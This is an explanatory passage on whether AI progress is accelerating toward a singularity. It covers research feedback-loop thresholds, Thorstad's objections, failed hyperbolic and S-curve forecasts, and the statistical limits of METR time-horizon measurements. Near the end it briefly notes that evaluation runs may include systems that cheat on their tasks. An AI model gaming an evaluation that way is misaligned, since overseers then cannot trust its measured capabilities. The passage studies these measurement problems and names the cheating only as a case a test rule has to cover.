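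A loop below the threshold can still speed up efficiency growth a lot. At 9%, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. If that product held while staff and chips kept growing as before, efficiency would eventually grow at least 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without AI's help. Anthropic could therefore meet its twofold threshold even if the loop would fade once staff and chips stopped growing.

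The conclusion also depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% average. An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. If productivity went from twice to four times its old level during the last four points, it rose by 19% per point over those four points, well above the 15% threshold. But if staff actually became only twice as productive, the average is about 4%.

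### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that supporters of the singularity hypothesis have not justified its growth assumptions. The version he criticises requires acceleration to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this initially improbable, so he thinks it needs very strong evidence. His objections are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that resources and physical laws eventually limit growth. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

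Thorstad also examines the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's but was enough to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

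The equation for the loop already includes the growing difficulty of ideas, as β, which addresses part of Thorstad's objection that even slowly diminishing productivity becomes a heavy burden over many cycles. If r stays above 1, efficiency grows fast enough to overcome that burden. His objection therefore requires r to be below 1 or to fall below 1 eventually, and r was about 5 in his own example of chipmaking.

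Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's components became instantaneous, it would run only ten times faster. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though people always keep some tasks, but only because their share shrinks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which could cause growth spurts that stall when the remaining parts become the bottleneck. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

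Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the units. Each extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, has grown exponentially, so it meets his challenge if one accepts it as a measure of intelligence.

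His demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to meet. The estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, and they cover a small part of the growth a singularity would require. They have the same weakness he found in Chalmers's example. An r of 1.5 measured in 2026 would be good evidence that a spurt was possible, but it would not show that r would still be above 1 after another twenty doublings.

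## What the attempts share and what data a test would need

Thorstad's objection that a short record cannot support a long extrapolation also applies to most of the other attempts. The table compares the main attempts.

| Attempt and quantity | Series | Growth law | Rival law tested? | Date or verdict | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues: world population | 24 estimates over 2,000 years, the early ones poor | Hyperbola | No | Pole in 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Above the curve until about 1993, 70% below it by 2020 |
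| Roodman: gross world product | 12,000 years, mostly conjecture before 1500 | Hyperbola with random shocks | Only as a special case of the same equation | Median pole in 2047 | Growth well below the curve's |
| Modis: milestones | 28 events from lists he combined | S-curve | Yes, exponential growth per milestone | Change peaked about 1990 | He has moved the peak to about 2015 |
| Kurzweil: computing per dollar | 49 machines over a century | Double exponential | No, he rejected a hyperbola on theoretical grounds | A brain's worth for $1,000 around 2023 | About a hundredth of that |
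| Chaisson: energy rate density | A dozen main estimates, no error bars | Power law that he calls exponential | No | "Near", with no date | No result could count against it |
| Nordhaus: US economic statistics | 50 to 125 years, mostly official | Accelerating growth if capital replaces labour easily | Yes, growth with a limit | Not near, perhaps about 2100 | Capital's share still rising, productivity growth ordinary |
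| METR: time horizon | Seven years, errors of a factor of two or more | Exponential | Yes, linear and hyperbolic growth | No date | Still growing, but few tasks are long enough |
| Epoch AI: Capabilities Index | Three and a half years, dozens of benchmarks | Straight line, steeper since April 2024 | No curve with a pole | No date | Steady since 2024 |
| Cunningham and colleagues: AI's effect on AI research | Under two years, largely company figures | Self-sustaining above a threshold | Yes, growth that fades below it | Below the threshold | Too early to tell |

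### Recurring faults

The fitted poles range from 2004, for Panov's milestones, to about 2080, which Sandberg reports for a study of Western economic crises by Laurent Nottale and colleagues. The dates can differ because the series measure different things, but they cannot all mark the same event.

Some of these quantities, such as population and energy rate density, stopped tracking technological capability or never tracked it well. Time horizons have a similar weakness outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which the time people needed for a task was a poor guide to whether AI could do it: METR's own trial with questions about videos, and a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of paid work.

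Nathan Witkin objects in Transformer that, even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The AI system never has to deal with other agents, seldom has to conserve a scarce resource and is rarely penalised for a mistake. METR acknowledges these differences. If AI is improving faster at tidy tasks than at untidy ones, the time horizon will rise faster than the systems' usefulness.

Choosing data after seeing the trend is most obvious in lists of milestones, but it also happens with measured series. Pedersen, for example, used the only one of his five series that gave a finite date. If someone tries enough noisy series, one will appear by chance to head towards infinity at a finite date. Different choices of data can also reverse the conclusion. Robert Aunger, who like Chaisson studied the flow of energy through successive systems, found that the gaps between major transitions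 had stopped shrinking about a century ago. According to Sandberg, Aunger concluded that this ruled out a technological singularity.

Missing error bars and missing rival curves make each other worse. Without error bars, nobody knows how far the data must stray from a curve before the curve fails. A good fit also shows little more than that the quantity rose if no rival curve was fitted to the same data. Von Foerster's group published a margin of error for its date, but the margin was valid only if the hyperbola was the right curve, and it wasn't.

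### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve slows in proportion to how much of its ceiling the quantity has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is growing only 1% more slowly than an exponential that started at the same rate. If a quantity starts out doubling every four months and has a ceiling 100 times its present level, it will be 7% below the exponential after a year and 18% below after eighteen months. It will reach its inflection point after about 26 months, when it is half as large as the exponential.

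Any logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling has, at its inflexion, about half the value of the exponential it first followed. METR's usual error is also about a factor of two. A single measurement with that much error therefore cannot distinguish an S-curve from an exponential until about the inflexion, when half the growth has already happened.

Better measurement does not always help predict where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical until the lower one starts to slow, so even infinitely many perfect readings before then could not distinguish them. Three perfect readings determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic.

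The early part of a process may also involve different people from the later part. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and their purchases may not help predict when everyone else will stop buying. AI may have a similar division between kinds of task. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rapid growth on the first kind of task is then weak evidence about the ceiling for the second.

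Forecasts of epidemics have often failed for these reasons. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in Covid-19 cases in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high. They also simulated an outbreak and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real inflexion arrived, each new fit placed it close to the date of the forecast. Oil forecasters have made the same mistake. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose.

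At least two of the S-curves described earlier fit this pattern. The inflexion that Ge and colleagues found came five months before the end of their data, and Modis's two peaks came about five and eight years before the ends of his lists.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, estimated the size of such errors by fitting logistic curves to some 35,000 simulated series. In one of their results, which Modis (2007) cites in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, the data cover about half the curve, each point is accurate to about 10%, and the estimated ceiling is accurate to 20%, with 95% confidence. This is close to a best case, because data covering half the curve already reach the inflexion, an error of 10% is much smaller than a factor of two, and the simulated series were known to be logistic.

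Modis also warns that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that errors in the data make this worse. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considers within the expected error. Because of this bias, a fitted S-curve that levels off early is weak evidence that growth will do the same.

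Exponential forecasts have errors of their own, and these can look like a change in the growth law. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond modelled the falling costs of 53 technologies as random walks with a steady drift. In such a model, each year's surprise shifts the rest of the path permanently. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is proportional to

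τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from uncertainty about the drift. With ten years of data, the two are equal for a forecast ten years ahead. A few good years in a row can therefore lift a series permanently above its old trend line and look like acceleration, even if the underlying growth rate has not changed.

### A pole four years away

Suppose some measure of AI now doubles every four months, a growth rate of 3·ln 2, or about 2.08, a year. It may be growing exponentially, or it may be following a hyperbola with the same current growth rate and a pole four years away, in late 2030. For the hyperbola, k, the growth rate multiplied by the time left, is about 8.3.

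| Years from now | Exponential | Hyperbola | Ratio | Hyperbola's current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 | 3 months |
| 2 | 64 | 320 | 5 | 2 months |
| 3 | 512 | 102,000 | 200 | 1 month |

If we know the present level and growth rate exactly, and each reading may be wrong by a factor of two, a single reading could separate the curves after about 17 months, when the hyperbola is twice as high as the exponential. If we don't know them exactly, an exponential that starts slightly lower and doubles every 2.9 months stays within a factor of 1.3 of the hyperbola for two years. The evidence for a pole therefore has to come from the upward bend on a semi-log plot, not from fast growth alone.

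Suppose someone takes a reading every three months, with independent errors that stay within a factor of two 95% of the time, and tests for a bend at the usual 5% significance level. The test has about a one-in-three chance of detecting the bend after two years, and about a nine-in-ten chance after two and a half years.

The errors for recent systems are larger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, or a factor of about 3.6 in each direction. With errors of a factor of four, the chance of detecting the bend reaches nine in ten after three years instead of two and a half. The extra wait is short because the curves separate quickly near the pole, but the result would arrive only a year before the pole.

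Older readings would help. On this hyperbola, the doubling time was six months two years ago. Adding two years of past readings, equally accurate and made with the same tasks, would give the test about a four-in-five chance of detecting the bend after another year and a half. These estimates are optimistic, because real progress comes in jumps like those in Farmer and Lafond's random walks. Using the same tasks for every reading also introduces some shared errors that repetition does not remove.

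Shared errors are dangerous when they grow or shrink as the systems improve. An error that multiplies every reading by the same factor moves the line up or down on a semi-log plot without bending it. Moss estimated that METR's 80% time horizons were roughly ten times too long, but found that correcting them changed his forecast dates by about a year at most.

A more distant pole would be much harder to detect. If it were ten years away instead of four, the hyperbola would be only 1.6 times as high as the exponential after two years.

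For time horizons, a lack of long enough tasks may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the errors. In late 2026 the best systems had a horizon of about one working week, so the table's figures for the two curves can also be read as horizons in working weeks. After two years, the exponential gives a little over one working year and the hyperbola more than six. After three years, they give about ten years and 2,000 years. Nobody can time a person on tasks that long, so METR's present method could not follow either curve to the point where they clearly separate. Kinniment and colleagues already reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

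### What the data would have to look like

A useful series needs a natural unit, such as hours, seconds or dollars, and no ceiling. Points on Epoch's index are not a natural unit, since Epoch chose the scale. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends checking the units before taking a score seriously, and tracking milestones of capability, usage, economic impact and investment instead of one overall number. Usage and investment have natural units, but according to the post, such data arrive later and are harder to collect. Tracking milestones would also bring back the problem of deciding what counts as a milestone.

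A natural unit is also not enough if its relation to difficulty changes along the scale, as it does for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian therefore propose publishing two plots with every set of horizons. One shows how difficult each task is for AI against the time it takes people. The other shows how the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length changes from one system to the next. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, the first plot would show it, and readers could give less weight to a jump in the horizon from weeks to months.

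The most suitable existing series may be the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The unit is time, the task has stayed the same, and the records are public. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 documented improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The total speedup was 33-fold, or about five doublings in roughly two years. Speed has no fixed upper limit, although a real computer cannot keep halving the training time for ever.

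METR has used the speedrun to compare AI with human researchers. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI systems then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Of the two best systems, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

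This is a good design because it records the resources used for research as well as the result. If METR repeated it with each new generation of AI, outsiders could see whether AI needed fewer resources to make the same progress, and how quickly that was changing. The current figures are rough, as METR stresses, and the project is tiny. At 16 hours for each 1%, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Progress on such a small problem might run out long before progress in AI as a whole.

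The definition must also stay the same. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, which makes its older and newer horizons hard to compare. It needed longer tasks. When tasks have to change, evaluators can keep the results more comparable by testing several old systems on the new tasks and several new systems on the old ones. Companies withdraw old systems, so evaluators would need to keep access to a few of them.

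The statistical definition matters too. Moss found 80% horizons far shorter than METR's, but a statistician who works with METR used similar data and found them about twice as long as METR's. This may be partly because Moss included tasks whose human completion times were only estimates.

METR publishes error intervals that are better than any available for world population in 1960. But it calculates them as if the human times were exact, and Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks the time is an expert's estimate because valid timings were missing. Timing more people would be expensive. METR typically has about four human attempts per task. At $150 an hour, paying four people to work 160 hours each on one month-long task would cost $96,000, and a reliable suite would need dozens of such tasks.

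METR's record already covers enough doublings. Task length doubles about fifteen times between GPT-2's few seconds and a working week, although about four of these doublings lie between two and 30 minutes, where the time a person takes is a poor guide to a task's difficulty.

Readings are also frequent, but they come when companies release new systems. A company that holds back a system for months can make steady progress look like a pause followed by a jump. Evaluators could avoid this by testing each company's best system, released or not, on fixed dates four times a year.

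That requires independent access, which outsiders had only in part in 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, but Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data on its own use of AI than OpenAI has. Without such data from every leading company, nobody can tell whether differences between the companies come from their systems or from how each one counts.

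The largest gap in the data is the lack of full records of research inputs. For each reading, a company would need to report staff hours, the computing used for experiments, the computing used by AI agents and the money spent. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only fragments of this, so outsiders have to guess the rest, as Whitfill and Wu did for research computing. Without these records, growth that feeds on itself looks the same as growth from buying more chips. Sandberg suggested looking for feedback loops with increasing returns to detect an acceleration early, which requires data on both inputs and outputs.

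Finally, a test needs a rule for judging the result, set before the data arrive. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration is such a rule, but hiring or new chips could trigger it. A rule for the example above could use the number of doublings between late 2026 and late 2028, which is 6 on the exponential and 8.3 on the hyperbola. Fewer than seven would count against a pole in 2030. More than seven would count against steady growth at the present rate, but would support a pole only if the second year brought clearly more doublings than the first, as on this hyperbola, where the first year brings 3.5 and the second 4.9. The rule should also cover how to score runs in which the system cheats.

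A similar rule could apply to predictions of a plateau. The model by Ge and colleagues multiplies several S-curves together. In its simplest version, the curves are equally steep, and the combined growth rate falls by the same amount each time one of them passes its inflexion. With two curves, the growth rate halves at the first inflexion, well before the plateau. Someone who expects a plateau for this reason could therefore name in advance the date by which the doubling time should have doubled.
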